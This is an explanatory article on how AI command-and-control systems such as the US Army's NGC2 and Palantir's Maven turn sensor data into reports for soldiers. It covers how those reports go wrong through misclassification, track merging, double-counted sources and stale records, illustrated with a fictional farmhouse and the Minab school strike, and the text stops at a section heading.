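# When an AI command-and-control system and the soldiers it informs disagree

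## How an AI command-and-control system gets a report to a soldier

An AI command-and-control system is software that gathers sensor data, intelligence and orders, combines them partly by machine learning, and passes the result to commanders and soldiers. Military staffs used to do most of the combining by hand, but software now does a growing share. Some of the soldiers who receive its output are close enough to see what it describes. For example, a sergeant on a foot patrol might see an armed figure at the upstairs window of a farmhouse that the sergeant's device marks as clear.

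Here, a report is any statement the system gives a soldier, whether a map symbol, an alert, a recommendation or text. An observation is anything soldiers perceive themselves, directly or through a sensor they control. Video from a drone the patrol flies is an observation, but if a distant headquarters flies the drone and the system processes the video, the patrol receives a report. In human-machine teaming, people and a machine share a task and each relies on the other's output. The patrol learns from the system what is behind the next hill, and some of the system's information comes from people like the sergeant.

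### From the drone to the sergeant's screen

The farm, times and figures in this example are fictional. At 05:30 soldiers at an observation post saw a pickup truck and several armed men in the farmyard and reported it. At 06:10 a drone under battalion control filmed the farm for thirty seconds. The patrol arrived at 06:50.

A drone's camera records thirty seconds of footage and adds a time and a position. The footage shows a truck pulling out of the yard of a house and turning east, with the upstairs windows in shadow. It doesn't show the inside of the house, anything outside the frame, or what happens after the recording ends.

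A classifier, a machine-learning model trained on labelled pictures, then processes the frames. It draws a box round anything that resembles one of its categories and attaches a label and a score, here "pickup truck, 0.91". Other software can search and count these labels. The output leaves out nearly all of the picture, along with every box whose score falls below a threshold that engineers or operators set in advance. If the threshold is 0.5 and a shape in one window scored 0.2 as a person, the shape is missing from every later step. Pfaff (2026), in *Fighting with Data*, a US Army War College monograph on AI in command systems, points out that people can check a classifier's "tank" label against the sensor data. They can do so only if somebody has kept the footage and they have time to look.

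The next step is data fusion, which combines several sources into one estimate of what is where. The system keeps a track for each object, a continuing record of its position, identity and time of last update. The 05:30 sighting opened a track for the truck and its armed men. The software now has to determine whether the truck in the footage is the same one. It calculates where the first truck could have been by 06:10, compares place and type, and adds the new detection to the existing track if the match is close enough. An analyst may or may not confirm the match.

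Fusion also merges measurements. Suppose the drone places the truck 100 metres east of the gate with a typical error of 10 metres, and a ground radar places it at 130 metres with a typical error of 20. A standard method weights each figure by one over the square of its error, so the drone's figure gets four times the weight of the radar's, which gives (4 × 100 + 1 × 130) / 5 = 106 metres. If the two errors are independent, the merged figure has a typical error of about 9 metres, smaller than either sensor's alone. Several measurements over time also give the track a heading and a speed. However, the merged track no longer shows that the sensors disagreed by 30 metres. It may also omit a fact that matters more at the farmhouse, that no sensor counted who got into the truck. The armed men were part of the track while the truck stood in the yard, so the record shows them travelling down the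 road with it.

A software rule or an analyst assigns the status "clear", which no sensor detects. Pfaff describes how such systems file information under conceptual objects, each a "bucket" for everything about one person, place or thing. The farmhouse is one such object. Once the truck's track has left, no hostile track remains at the farmhouse, so the rule, or an analyst looking at the same map, sets its status to clear. Infantry usually call a building clear after soldiers have gone through its rooms, but here the word means only that the system has no current record of an enemy there.

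A well-built system records the provenance of that status, meaning which sources a report rests on, how old they are and how they were processed. For the farmhouse, it would list the observation post at 05:30, the drone and the radar at 06:10, the classifier's score and the match between the two trucks.

The track and the farmhouse's status then enter the common operational picture, the shared map of friendly, enemy and other objects that all units see. heise online's *Palantir* reproduces an example from the Maven Smart System, a satellite view of an island in the South China Sea overlaid with unit symbols, targets and range rings. On the shared map, the positions of the patrol and neighbouring units now appear beside the farmhouse, and the company commander sees the same mark as the sergeant. The map leaves out most of the scores, error estimates and earlier positions because displaying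 them all would make it unreadable.

Last, the device turns the entry into a symbol, alert or text that a person can take in quickly. It might outline the farmhouse in green, or sound an alert only when a hostile track comes within 300 metres. A text might read "Farm clear as of 06:10". Without the time, the sergeant could not tell from the text that the evidence is forty minutes old. If the radio link fails, the device may keep displaying the last version it received.

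Information also travels upward. In *Army Breaks "New" Ground Connecting Weapons Systems For War*, Osborn (2026) interviews a 4th Infantry Division officer who describes how data from many sources goes into a layer open to all echelons, informs the commander and then returns to the tactical level. If the sergeant types in "armed man, upstairs window, 06:50", that observation becomes one of the sources, and a neighboring platoon receives it as a report.

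### A fact, a recommendation and an order

The software can draw the same arrow on a sergeant's map for a report of fact, a recommendation or an order. An arrow that runs past a farmhouse to a bridge may show the route another patrol is taking, or the route a planning application has calculated as quickest. Or the company commander may have drawn it to order the sergeant to take that route.

The sergeant's sighting of a figure at the window affects a report of fact, a recommendation and an order differently. A report of fact is true or false at a given time, and evidence can settle which. A recommendation depends on facts and on aims such as speed or concealment. If the system recommended the quickest route on the assumption that the farmhouse was clear, the sighting undermines that recommendation, even though the screen still shows the same arrow. Pfaff notes that nobody can know in advance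 whether an AI-generated course of action will work, so it cannot be checked as simply as a classifier's label. An order comes from a person with authority, and the system only transmits it. The order does not lapse merely because a fact behind it turns out to be false, so the sergeant has to report the sighting, ask for guidance, or act within whatever discretion the commander left.

### Next Generation Command and Control

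The US Army is fielding Next Generation Command and Control, or NGC2, to replace older systems that each served a single function such as artillery, logistics or airspace. An Army simulations officer quoted in *Simulated threat environment pushes the Army's NGC2 network to its limits* (Borgeson, 2026) divides NGC2 into a transport layer that moves data, a data layer that stores, shares and manages it, and an application layer with the tools soldiers use. *III Armored Corps receiving baseline NGC2 capabilities* (Lawrence, 2026) lists four layers, with computing infrastructure as a separate one. In the farmhouse example, the track is stored in the data layer, the map is an application, and the transport layer carries the mark to the sergeant over private 5G, a satellite or a ground link.

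The U.S. Army's *Army and industry align on common data baseline* (2026) reports that the defence technology company Anduril leads work on the data layer with its Lattice software, while Palantir contributes its Foundry platform and Raft supplies registries and tools that transform data. Military Times' *Anduril awarded contract to expand US Army’s next-gen battlefield command system* (2026) also lists Striveworks, and reports that Anduril's contract of 30 September is worth $162.8 million, with options that could raise it to $1.8 billion over five years. Military Times' *US Army taps 9 companies to build next-gen command and control* (2026) reports that the Army chose nine other companies for the application layer, including General Dynamics Mission Systems, Onebrief and Rune Technologies, at a total of $93.6 million for one year. One mark on a handset can therefore depend on software from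 several suppliers, and tracing its full provenance requires each of them to have kept and passed on its part of the record.

NGC2 is the system the sergeant is more likely to have. The Army says that it lets "every echelon from Soldier to Corps" run applications and AI. Photographs in the U.S. Army's *Army leaders* (2026) show an infantry company commander and a small-unit leader with NGC2 devices during the July 2026 trials at Fort Irwin, California. In an earlier NGC2 exercise in January, a staff sergeant and a platoon leader from the same division used the Android Team Awareness Kit, a map application for phones and tablets. But Military Times reports just over 2,500 devices in the division's May exercise, and a US division has well over 10,000 soldiers, so most of them would not have had a handset even if every device were one.

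The 4th and 25th Infantry Divisions tested the prototype, with Anduril as lead contractor for the 4th and Lockheed Martin for the 25th. On 29 July the Army declared NGC2 ready to scale, while the 4th Division's commander called it "functional but not optimized". Lawrence reports that III Armored Corps is receiving only the transport and infrastructure layers for now and will add the data and application layers later. I Corps, which covers the Pacific, is to get all four layers, and the Army had begun delivering the corps's software by mid-October.

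The date for completing the NGC2 rollout is not firm. Anduril gives the end of 2027 for I Corps and says there is no fixed plan for the divisions after it, according to Defense Daily's *NGC2 Architecture To Be Deployed Across Army’s I Corps*. The corps commander hopes to finish by the end of fiscal 2027, which falls in September. He told reporters that this depends on resources, according to Ceder (2026) in *Timing to roll out US Army’s NGC2 depends on funds, commander says*. Congress had not yet settled the Army's request for $904 million at that point. Most American patrols would therefore not have the full system in autumn 2026.

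### The Maven Smart System

The Pentagon launched Project Maven in 2017 to adopt software that detects, tags and tracks objects and people in images and video from aircraft and satellites, according to DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026). Palantir's Maven Smart System puts such detections on a digital map with intelligence reports, drone video, satellite imagery and other feeds. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) reports that the system is used by every US combatant command, the headquarters that run operations in a region or a function. NATO bought it for its European headquarters in 2025 and declared it fully ready in June 2026, though Germany and France have not adopted it for their own forces, according to TVN24's *Obawy o system NATO. Producent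 zapewnia*.

*More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports a Pentagon official's remarks that the system had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and over 100,000 in September. Most public information about these users suggests that they are analysts or headquarters staff. *Army's Combined Arms Command to integrate Maven C2 smart system into training* (Stenson, 2026) describes Maven as a way to automate tasks that soldiers did on older command-post software. It also describes an eight-hour course for operators and separate teaching for field-grade officers (majors and colonels).

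The Marine Corps has extended access to Maven further down the ranks. Since 1 October, its licence has offered accounts to personnel "at any echelon within the specified commands", on any network they may use. Before that, only certain units had access, and only over a secret network. Marines also file their situation reports through a Maven application, according to *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026). But they need a terminal and a connection to use an account, and a patrol on foot may have neither.

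In March the deputy defence secretary, Steve Feinberg, ordered that Maven become a program of record, with its own budget line, by the end of September. A former senior defence official told DefenseScoop that the thing to watch was whether Maven would remain a means of sharing intelligence and an operational picture or become a platform for command, which the official called "two fundamentally different things". If it became a command platform, an arrow on the sergeant's map would be an order rather than information.

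### Which parts use machine learning

Language models were added to Maven later than image classifiers and do different work. TVN24's *Problemy Pentagonu z AI. "Nie można po prostu podłączyć i uruchomić"*, which relays BBC reporting, describes how data from Maven went to Anthropic's language model, Claude, and to other language models, which helped to identify possible targets. The technology also helped staff prepare one-page reports for their superiors. The Pentagon told the BBC in October 2026 that it had stopped using Anthropic's products after a dispute over the company's safeguards, as MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told* reports. According to Clubic's *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic*, Palantir's technology chief says the replacements are models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, along with openly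 downloadable ones such as Nvidia's Nemotron. He also says the change did not affect operations, though this is a supplier's own claim. Officers who had learned where one model's summaries tended to be wrong would have had to learn this again for the next model, perhaps without any change in how the screen looked.

The U.S. Army promised AI for NGC2 in its announcement of 31 July but did not specify which applications contain language models. Much of either system is ordinary software that routes messages, stores records, draws maps and fills in forms. Fusion can be done with or without machine learning. The weighted average above needs none, while matching one truck to another may use a trained model. The sergeant's screen can show results from all these methods together.

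| On the screen | What typically produces it | What someone could check it against |
|---|---|---|
| A friendly unit's symbol | A satellite-navigation position and ordinary software | A radio call to the unit |
| An enemy vehicle's symbol | An image classifier, then fusion | The stored footage |
| "Clear" on a building | A rule or an analyst's entry, on top of classifiers and fusion | The footage, its time and what it failed to cover |
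| A written summary | A person, a template or a language model | The original reports, if the summary identifies them |
| A suggested route | A planning application, with or without machine learning | The facts it assumes; the outcome only afterwards |

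## What the system tells soldiers that they cannot see for themselves

A patrol at a farmhouse can see the front wall, some windows and part of the yard. The soldiers can learn about a truck that left before they arrived, or a neighbouring platoon on the far side of the wood, only through the AI command-and-control system. The case for relying on the system is that it covers ground the soldiers cannot see and shows them where friendly units are, in time for them to act.

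### Sight beyond the patrol's own view

On flat ground a standing person can see about five kilometres, and hedges, buildings and hills often cut that to a few hundred metres. A drone or satellite can observe the ground behind these obstacles from above, and radar works at night and through smoke. Stored reports also cover recent events, such as the 05:30 sighting, that the patrol could not have discovered however carefully it looked.

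Soldiers can extend their own view a little by flying drones. Scouts from the 4th Infantry Division did so at Fort Irwin in July 2026, and DefenseScoop's *More reach, more to carry, more to learn* (2026) describes how they weighed the added reach against the extra load and reliability problems. But a patrol has few people to watch the video, and other units' sensors produce far more video than the patrol's own drones.

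Without the Maven Smart System, the Army staffs that coordinate artillery, missiles and air strikes had no easy access to images from commercial and military satellites, according to *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The system's software highlights images that may contain targets, and intelligence analysts review them.

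Ukraine uses similar software along an active front. Its Delta system began as a digital map and now serves the whole military, according to *Mission Command's Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management* (Matei and Reed, 2025). Delta's Avengers application searches thousands of video streams at once for enemy equipment, and a platform called Vezha processes drone footage for analysts. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) also lists GisArta and Kropyva among the Ukrainian systems that combine sensor data and offer recommendations.

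The evidence for Delta mostly concerns how widely it can share information. The strongest evidence in Matei and Reed's article is a NATO exercise in July 2024, where Delta proved compatible with 15 command-and-control systems from 10 countries. Compatibility means that a track can pass from one army's map to another's, whether or not it is correct. The article also opens with a captain near Bakhmut requesting a strike after an AI alert about an armoured column, but the scene reads as an illustration rather than a documented event.

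### Where friendly units are

A friendly unit's symbol is usually more dependable than an enemy's because the unit reports its own position. A device in the vehicle or on the soldier calculates the position from navigation satellites and transmits it at intervals with an identifier, so nobody has to identify the unit from an image. The error is normally a few metres plus the distance the unit has moved since its last transmission. A vehicle driving at 30 km/h may be 500 metres from its symbol after one minute without an update.

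Maj. Gen. Patrick Ellis, who commands the 4th Infantry Division, distinguished between the two kinds of symbol when he told reporters what had worked at Fort Irwin. He said the division could see where its own soldiers were and "where we perceived the enemy to be", according to Axios' *Army turns "the dials up" on next-gen networking in California desert* (2026). DefenseScoop's *‘Ready, but not done’* (2026) offers some independent support for the claim about the division's own soldiers. Its reporter spent four days at the exercise, spoke with dozens of soldiers, vendors and officials, and found that small units generally considered the live location tracking useful.

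The system can track only people who carry a working transmitter. A civilian, an allied patrol on another network or a soldier with a flat battery has no symbol on the display, so a figure at a farmhouse window who has no symbol is not necessarily an enemy.

### Less time between detection and action

A truck at 30 km/h covers two kilometres in four minutes. If a report of a moving object's position was correct when it was made, it is more accurate the sooner it arrives.

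The Army's older process for firing a howitzer loses much of this time in handoffs between cells. Breaking Defense's *In NGC2 first, Army uses beta artillery data tool in howitzer strike* (2025) describes the steps: an intelligence platform sends a target to a strike cell, which vets it largely by hand; a second cell checks the airspace and picks a weapon; a third picks the artillery unit; and a fourth sends the data to the guns. NGC2's artillery application speeds up this sequence and does some of the analysis itself. Automating a step also removes a chance for someone to check whether the target is really there.

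The 4th Infantry Division first fired a howitzer with the new application in September 2025, during Ivy Sting 1 at Fort Carson, Colorado. It used the old and the new software on one target each, which is too few for a comparison, and officials called the event a validation rather than a stress test. In rehearsals a few days earlier, a fault in how the old system counts days had delayed its users by more than two hours, while soldiers using the new application were online before they had finished digging in the gun. Defence Industry Europe's *Anduril and U.S. Army showcase next-gen command and control with NGC2* gives a connection time of under 30 seconds, a figure that appears to come from Anduril.

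An artillery sergeant major quoted in the U.S. Army's *Two divisions team up to transform the Army* claims that sending data from machine to machine also improves accuracy by "taking out the element of human error". That is plausible for typing errors, since one wrong digit in a grid reference can move a target by kilometres. But if a sensor supplies a wrong position, the software will still transmit it.

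Matei and Reed cite public reports that turning satellite imagery into a strike recommendation takes less than a minute with Maven, down from 12 hours. According to Probasco, the 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of the 2003 Iraq war's cell for urgent targets with roughly 20 people in its own targeting cell. The Iraq war cell had more than 2,000 staff, and many regard it as the most efficient in US military history.

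Probasco's team interviewed members of the corps, Pentagon staff and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024, and watched one development exercise. They studied how the Army developed Maven and deliberately left out details of its use. The corps achieved its result in exercises that progress from simulations to firing live rounds at practice targets, whereas the 2003 cell worked in a war. The comparison is also of efficiency and includes no count of misidentified targets. Kahn and colleagues cite the study for a hundredfold cut in the time needed to target accurately, but Probasco's comparison shows a hundredfold difference in staff.

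Army leaders hope that Maven will let units make 1,000 targeting decisions an hour. If a cell of 20 people made all of them, each person would have 72 seconds per decision, which would leave little time to go back to the footage.

*What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war in Iran, ten times what was possible before. The number of strikes does not measure how many targets the system had labelled correctly.

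Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*, citing Defense One, reports that a week into combat trials Maven's algorithm identified people, vehicles and types of building with about 80% accuracy. That figure does not separate objects the algorithm missed from objects it mislabelled, and it is too old to describe the current software. Probasco's interviews give a better idea of how accuracy varies in use. Soldiers noticed that one algorithm performed worse as the weather shifted and had the developers improve it, and operators switched algorithms off when they saw accuracy fall.

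### What the Army's exercises measured

In the Ivy Sting 2 exercise in autumn 2025, software identified a tank in drone video and generated a fire mission. Ellis explained in a press briefing, transcribed in the U.S. Army's *Next Generation Command and Control* (2025), that the division had spent the previous week training the model on the old vehicles its gunners use as targets on that range. The exercise therefore showed that a detection could be passed from a drone to a gun, but not that the software would recognise an unfamiliar tank under a camouflage net. Breaking Defense reports that target recognition in the Ivy Sting series identified one target, and that the Army still hoped to have it distinguish between several.

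Ivy Mass, the division's exercise in May 2026, was a harder test, with a live opposing force and a team that jammed and hacked the network. The goals that Bailey and Walker (2026) list in *Ivy Mass exercises NGC2 at division scale*, an Army account, include a shorter time from sensor to decision, less mental load on soldiers and better availability of critical systems, but not the accuracy of the information that arrives.

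The largest trial was Project Convergence Capstone 6, which ran for ten days at Fort Irwin in July 2026 and involved more than 90 technologies. DefenseScoop reports about 10,000 soldiers, while Terrill (2026), in *Army's new battlefield command system ready to scale*, counts about 10,000 participants, including allied forces and industry partners. Ellis later said about 8,900 people. Borgeson describes how the organisers linked live troops and an opposing regiment to simulators and computer-generated forces, while over 100 assessors recorded the results. The officer in charge of the simulation said it mainly produced messages, to put a realistic volume of traffic on the network.

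Gen. Christopher LaNeve said in the U.S. Army's announcement that the exercise was testing "decision speed at the operational level, at scale". In *Soldiers employ NGC2 during Project Convergence Capstone 6* (Lee, 2026), a staff officer said that the exercise let the Army evaluate how quickly data moves across the network. The main published numbers come from a talk by Ellis, who said that processing took under four minutes per target and that the volume of fires rose by 60%. AFCEA, a military communications association, reported the talk in *The U.S. Army’s Next Generation Command and Control Is ‘Ready,’ Leader Says*, but gives no baseline for the 60% and no hit rate.

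Officials also admitted failures. Some equipment could not cope with the desert heat, and soldiers kept antennas working by covering them with T-shirts soaked in iced water. Soldiers told DefenseScoop's reporter that connection problems were fairly frequent and that some applications did not display all the data they needed. When data is missing, a patrol's map can look the same as it would if the area were empty. LaNeve said that the Army would walk away from products that did not work as advertised.

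The Army could measure the accuracy of the system's enemy symbols in such an exercise. Simulation staff know where every computer-generated vehicle is, and instruments at Fort Irwin's training centre record where live vehicles go. Assessors could compare the symbols with the vehicles' true positions at each minute and count how many were false, missing or late. They may have done so, but the Army's public accounts of the exercise don't include such a count.

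It is also unclear how well results from one division, with vendors close at hand, will carry over to others. The Army tentatively aims to equip 11 divisions and four corps with the full system by the end of fiscal 2032, according to *Army Modernization* (2026), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. GAO found that the Army had not taken important steps that could help it judge whether the effort can scale.

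### How far soldiers can trust their own eyes

On 14 April 1994, in daylight and clear weather, two US Air Force F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people on board. The lead pilot flew past the helicopters to identify them by eye and reported that they were Hinds, a Soviet-built type that Iraq flew. His wingman also flew past and did not correct him. The Black Hawks had US flags on them, but external fuel tanks on stub wings made their outline more like a Hind's. The pilots were flying fast, had little training in recognising helicopters, and expected no friendly aircraft ahead of them.

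Electronic identification failed that morning as well. The fighters' equipment queried the helicopters' transponders and got no reliable friendly reply, partly because the helicopters were using the wrong code for the area. Controllers aboard an American radar aircraft had been in contact with the helicopters earlier but did not warn the fighter pilots. A shared map of friendly positions could have prevented the shootdown, but only if it had shown the helicopters and been visible to the fighter pilots.

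Stress also affects what soldiers remember. Morgan and colleagues (2004), in *Accuracy of eyewitness memory for persons encountered during exposure to highly intense stress*, studied 509 military personnel at survival schools after a mock prisoner-of-war camp. Among those shown a live line-up a day after their release, 62% recognised the interrogator after a low-stress interrogation, compared with 30% after a high-stress one. The experiment tested memory for faces, so it is more relevant to what the sergeant reports after a firefight than to whether there is a figure at the window now.

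Friendly fire, some of which comes from mistaken identity, killed 35 of the 148 Americans who died in combat in the 1991 Gulf War, or 24%. The US Army installed Blue Force Tracker, which displays friendly positions on a map, in many vehicles before it invaded Iraq in 2003. A lower percentage after that date would not prove that tracking worked, because the percentage also depends on how many soldiers the enemy kills. The same 35 deaths would be 7% of 500 combat deaths. The two wars also differed in length, enemy and style of fighting, and no published comparison appears to isolate the effect of the trackers.

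A system that is usually right, and more reliable than soldiers overall, can still be wrong in most of its disputes with them. Suppose it marks 1,000 buildings clear and is right about 950. Patrols spot someone in 40 of the 50 occupied buildings and mistakenly think they see someone in 20 of the 950 empty ones. The system is then right in only 20 of the 60 disputes. If patrols made that mistake in 100 empty buildings, it would be right in 100 of 140. A processing time of four minutes does not help the sergeant decide whether there is a man at the window, and the Army has published no counts of this kind from Fort Irwin.

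## How the system's reports come to be wrong

If the armed men never got into the truck, the green mark on the farmhouse is wrong even though every sensor and program behind it worked as designed. Other errors start with a fault at one step, such as a wrong label or a mistyped position. Later steps usually pass the fault on because they receive the earlier step's result without the data used to produce it.

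The table lists the kinds of error that can enter a report, in order from the sensor to the text on the screen. Each has an example from the fictional farm, and the last column gives what a soldier or analyst might still notice.

| Error | Example at the farm | On the screen | Sign that may survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enemy deception | Fighters park a mock-up of a rocket launcher behind the barn | An enemy launcher | No crew, wheel marks or supply vehicles near it |
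| Misclassification | The classifier labels an irrigation pipe on a trailer "field gun" | An enemy gun, usually without the score | The footage, if somebody kept it |
| Wrong position | A truck at the next farm gets this farm's coordinates | An enemy truck in the yard | The yard is visibly empty |
| Two objects merged into one track | A second pickup drives off while the first is in the barn | One truck, heading east | An impossible speed, or a different colour or load |
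| One source counted twice | A villager's tip arrives by two routes | "Multiple sources" | The same details or phrases in both reports |
| Stale data | Armed men return at 06:30 | "Clear" | The time of the last look, if the map shows it |
| Missing coverage | No sensor ever saw the north side | "Clear", in the same green | The drone's flight path and camera direction |
| Text invented by a language model | A summary mentions a search that never took place | A fluent sentence | No original report contains the claim |

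### Wrong labels and wrong positions

A classifier can choose only among the categories in its training pictures. If none of those pictures showed irrigation equipment, a long pipe on a two-wheeled trailer gets the label of whatever category it most resembles, or no label at all. The confidence score is a poor guide to whether this has happened, because scores can stay high on unfamiliar objects while more of the labels are wrong. A score of 0.91 means a 91% chance of being right only if someone has checked many labels with that score and found about 91 in 100 correct. Even then, the result holds only for similar equipment, ground and weather.

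In 2003 the software in American Patriot air-defence batteries misclassified friendly aircraft as missiles. People make similar mistakes from video. In August 2021 US personnel followed a white Toyota through Kabul by drone for about eight hours, mistook its driver, an aid worker, for a bomber, and killed ten civilians. The watchers interpreted ordinary stops and cargo as further evidence that he was a bomber, so the long surveillance did not correct their mistake.

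The system can get an object's position wrong even when it labels the object correctly. To locate a truck seen by a drone's camera, software calculates where the camera's line of sight meets the ground, using the drone's own position, the direction of the camera and a stored model of the ground's height. If the camera points 30 degrees below the horizontal and the stored height is 20 metres too low, the calculated point lies 20 / tan 30°, or about 35 metres, beyond the truck, which is enough to move the symbol from a yard to the house next door. Mixed-up coordinate formats, faked satellite-navigation signals and mistyped digits can cause errors of kilometres. A sergeant who can see the truck in the yard can correct the symbol, but a gun crew ten kilometres away has only the coordinates.

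On 5 December 2001 a B-52 bomber dropped a 2,000-pound satellite-guided bomb on a position north of Kandahar in Afghanistan. US Special Forces held the position with Afghan fighters under Hamid Karzai, soon to be the country's interim leader. The bomb, which an Air Force controller on the ground had meant for a Taliban outpost, killed three American soldiers and at least five Afghans.

The well-known explanation comes from a senior defence official who spoke anonymously to the Washington Post in March 2002. The controller used a handheld GPS receiver to calculate the outpost's coordinates and gave them to a Navy fighter in degrees, minutes and seconds. Minutes later, he repeated the calculation because the bomber's crew needed decimal degrees, and then the receiver's battery died. When he replaced it, the receiver started up showing its own position, as designed. He did not know it did this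 and read those coordinates to the bomber. Central Command, which ran the war, had not publicly explained the mix-up when the Post published its article, so the battery story relies on that one official's account rather than a published investigation.

If the official was right, the coordinates were in the correct format and accurate to within metres, so nothing in them showed the error. Converting the fighter's coordinates for the same outpost and comparing them with the new ones would have shown a mismatch, and plotting the new ones on a map would have put them on the controller's own unit. A system such as NGC2 could automatically check every target against the positions of friendly units, but only those whose transmitters work.

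### Two trucks in one track

At 30 km/h a truck can cover 20 kilometres in the forty minutes between the two sightings at the farm, so the elapsed time rules out almost no pickup in the district. The system can then match the sightings only by location and appearance, and white pickups look alike. If the first truck is still in the barn and the one that left was a visitor's, the map shows the armed men several kilometres to the east while they are still in the house.

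More frequent looks make this less likely. With an update every ten seconds, a truck at the same speed moves only about 80 metres between looks, and few other vehicles will be within that distance. The software can still swap the identities of two vehicles that pass close to each other. It can also make the opposite mistake and open a second track for a truck it is already tracking, so that a patrol prepares for two trucks where there is one. When this happens, one of the two symbols often stops updating at the moment the other appears.

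### One source counted twice

Two reports that share an origin can look like independent confirmation. Suppose a neighbouring platoon talks to a villager near the farm:

1. At 05:40 the villager tells the platoon that there is a mortar in the barn, and a soldier types this into the system.
2. An analyst at battalion headquarters reads the entry and writes in the morning summary that local reporting indicates a mortar at the farm. The summary does not mention the platoon.
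3. The fusion software receives the entry and the summary. They have different authors, times and wording, and no record links them, so the software treats them as independent.
4. It raises its confidence in the mortar, and the map's text now reads "multiple sources".
5. The platoon sees the text and concludes that someone else has confirmed the villager's tip.

In an invented example, 200 of the 1,000 barns in an area hide a mortar. Villagers report mortars in 80 of those 200 and, through error or malice, in 80 of the other 800, so half of their tips are right. A second villager with separate knowledge and the same error rates would report mortars in 32 of the 80 correctly reported barns and 8 of the 80 wrongly reported ones. Two such tips together would be right in 32 cases out of 40, or 80%.

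The analyst's summary, however, repeats the first tip in all 160 cases, whether or not there is a mortar, so the probability should stay at 50%. Software that counts the summary as a report from a second villager will show 80%. A third copy will raise the figure to 94%, even though all three reports come from the same villager.

The same problem affects measurements. When software merges two independent positions that each have a typical error of 20 metres, the result has a typical error of about 14 metres. If the second position is a copy of the first, the software still calculates about 14 metres, but the typical error is still 20.

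Engineers have several defences against counting the same observation twice. Each report can carry an identifier for the first observation behind it, so that the software drops repeats. On Link 16, a radio network over which NATO aircraft and ships exchange tracks, only one unit at a time is responsible for reporting a given object. In 1997 Simon Julier and Jeffrey Uhlmann published covariance intersection, a way of merging estimates when nobody knows how closely their errors are related. For a drone with an error of 10 metres and a radar with an error of 20, it gives a combined error of 10 metres, whereas treating the errors as independent would give 9. The method is too cautious when the sources really are independent. Averaging ten separate readings with errors of 20 metres would reduce the error to about 6, but covariance intersection would still give 20.

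A report's identifier is lost when a person retells the report in new words or a language model summarises it without citing it. Soldiers can also receive their own reports back. If the sergeant enters a report of the armed man at the window and a red symbol appears on the farmhouse a minute later, the symbol may be based only on the sergeant's sighting.

### Old records and the school in Minab

A report that was true when filed can be false by the time someone uses it. A report of a moving truck's position goes out of date in seconds. Buildings change use more slowly, so an entry about one can stay in a database for years before it does harm.

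On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American war with Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports that there is no final count and that Iranian state media put the death toll at 168. Most of what the public knows about the American side comes from Bloomberg's interviews with anonymous officials, some of them directly involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation.

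Years before the strike on the Iranian school, US intelligence had correctly identified the site as part of a Revolutionary Guard compound. Commercial satellite images show that by 2017 walls and separate entrances divided the school from the base, and a 2018 image shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings. In 2019 an intelligence analyst noticed changes and wrote a remark in a digital tool, but the tool was not linked to the official database that the military uses to develop targets, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst’s missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026). Analysts reviewed the building several more times in the following years, and nobody updated the database. The article also cites a New York Times finding that targeting staff used seven-year-old imagery.

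That database, known as MIDB, dates from the 1980s and often depends on manual entry. In 2020, GAO described its deficiencies as long-standing, and its replacement is years late. According to a Pentagon targeting document revised in April 2026, MIDB is still the national database for both target lists and no-strike lists, which name the places that forces must not attack. If an outdated entry leads staff to list a school as a base and leave it off the no-strike list, comparing the two lists will reveal no conflict, because both rely on the same entry.

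The role of AI is less clear. The uncorrected classification went into the Maven Smart System with those of other potential targets, and the site emerged as one of the recommended targets for the first day. Officials told Bloomberg that Maven had done in several minutes much of the target-list work that used to take staff hours. They also said some Central Command personnel relied too much on its AI and expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, although it is not clear why they expected this. Palantir says it is not responsible for the underlying data and that no evidence shows a fault in its software. A person familiar with the work said that after the strike the company added functions that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. This suggests that Maven previously lacked such a check or had a weaker one.

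None of this is evidence that a model misidentified the school from an image. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (2026) likewise says that the available reporting does not establish that an AI system independently decided to attack it. The false classification was already in the database, and staff working on paper could have copied it too, but the speed and volume of the first day's strikes reduced the chance that a person would notice the error. The public does not know whether a model ranked the school above other sites or whether users could see the age of the imagery on their screens. No member of the Pentagon's civilian-harm teams reviewed the site, although such reviews had become routine, and the officials could not say whether a review would have raised concerns.

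A United Nations fact-finding mission reported in September that the school building was the intended point of impact, which would mean the error was in the choice of target and not a stray missile. The mission concluded that US forces had failed to update their intelligence and confirm that the building was a military objective, according to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, a Reuters report. It also found that the United States relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, whereas the officials said the site was on the list as a naval facility of the Guard. Both could be true, but no published evidence reconciles them, and the US State Department rejects the mission's findings altogether. The Pentagon had not released its own report by mid-October, and officials intended to hold it until after the November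 elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*.

The repeated reviews at Minab show why the date on a record can mislead. A database can store when someone last opened or saved an entry, or when a sensor last recorded the place, and only the second shows how old the evidence is. At the farm, a rule might recalculate the building's status at 06:45 and stamp it with that time, although the last footage is from 06:10. The sergeant would then see a report marked 06:45 that is based on footage 35 minutes older.

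An automatic comparison with newer images or public maps can catch some of these cases. The article on the analyst's remark mentions Google Maps as a possible source. The comparison works for a school with a painted playground, but not for a man who entered a house ten minutes ago.

### "Nothing detected" and "nothing there"

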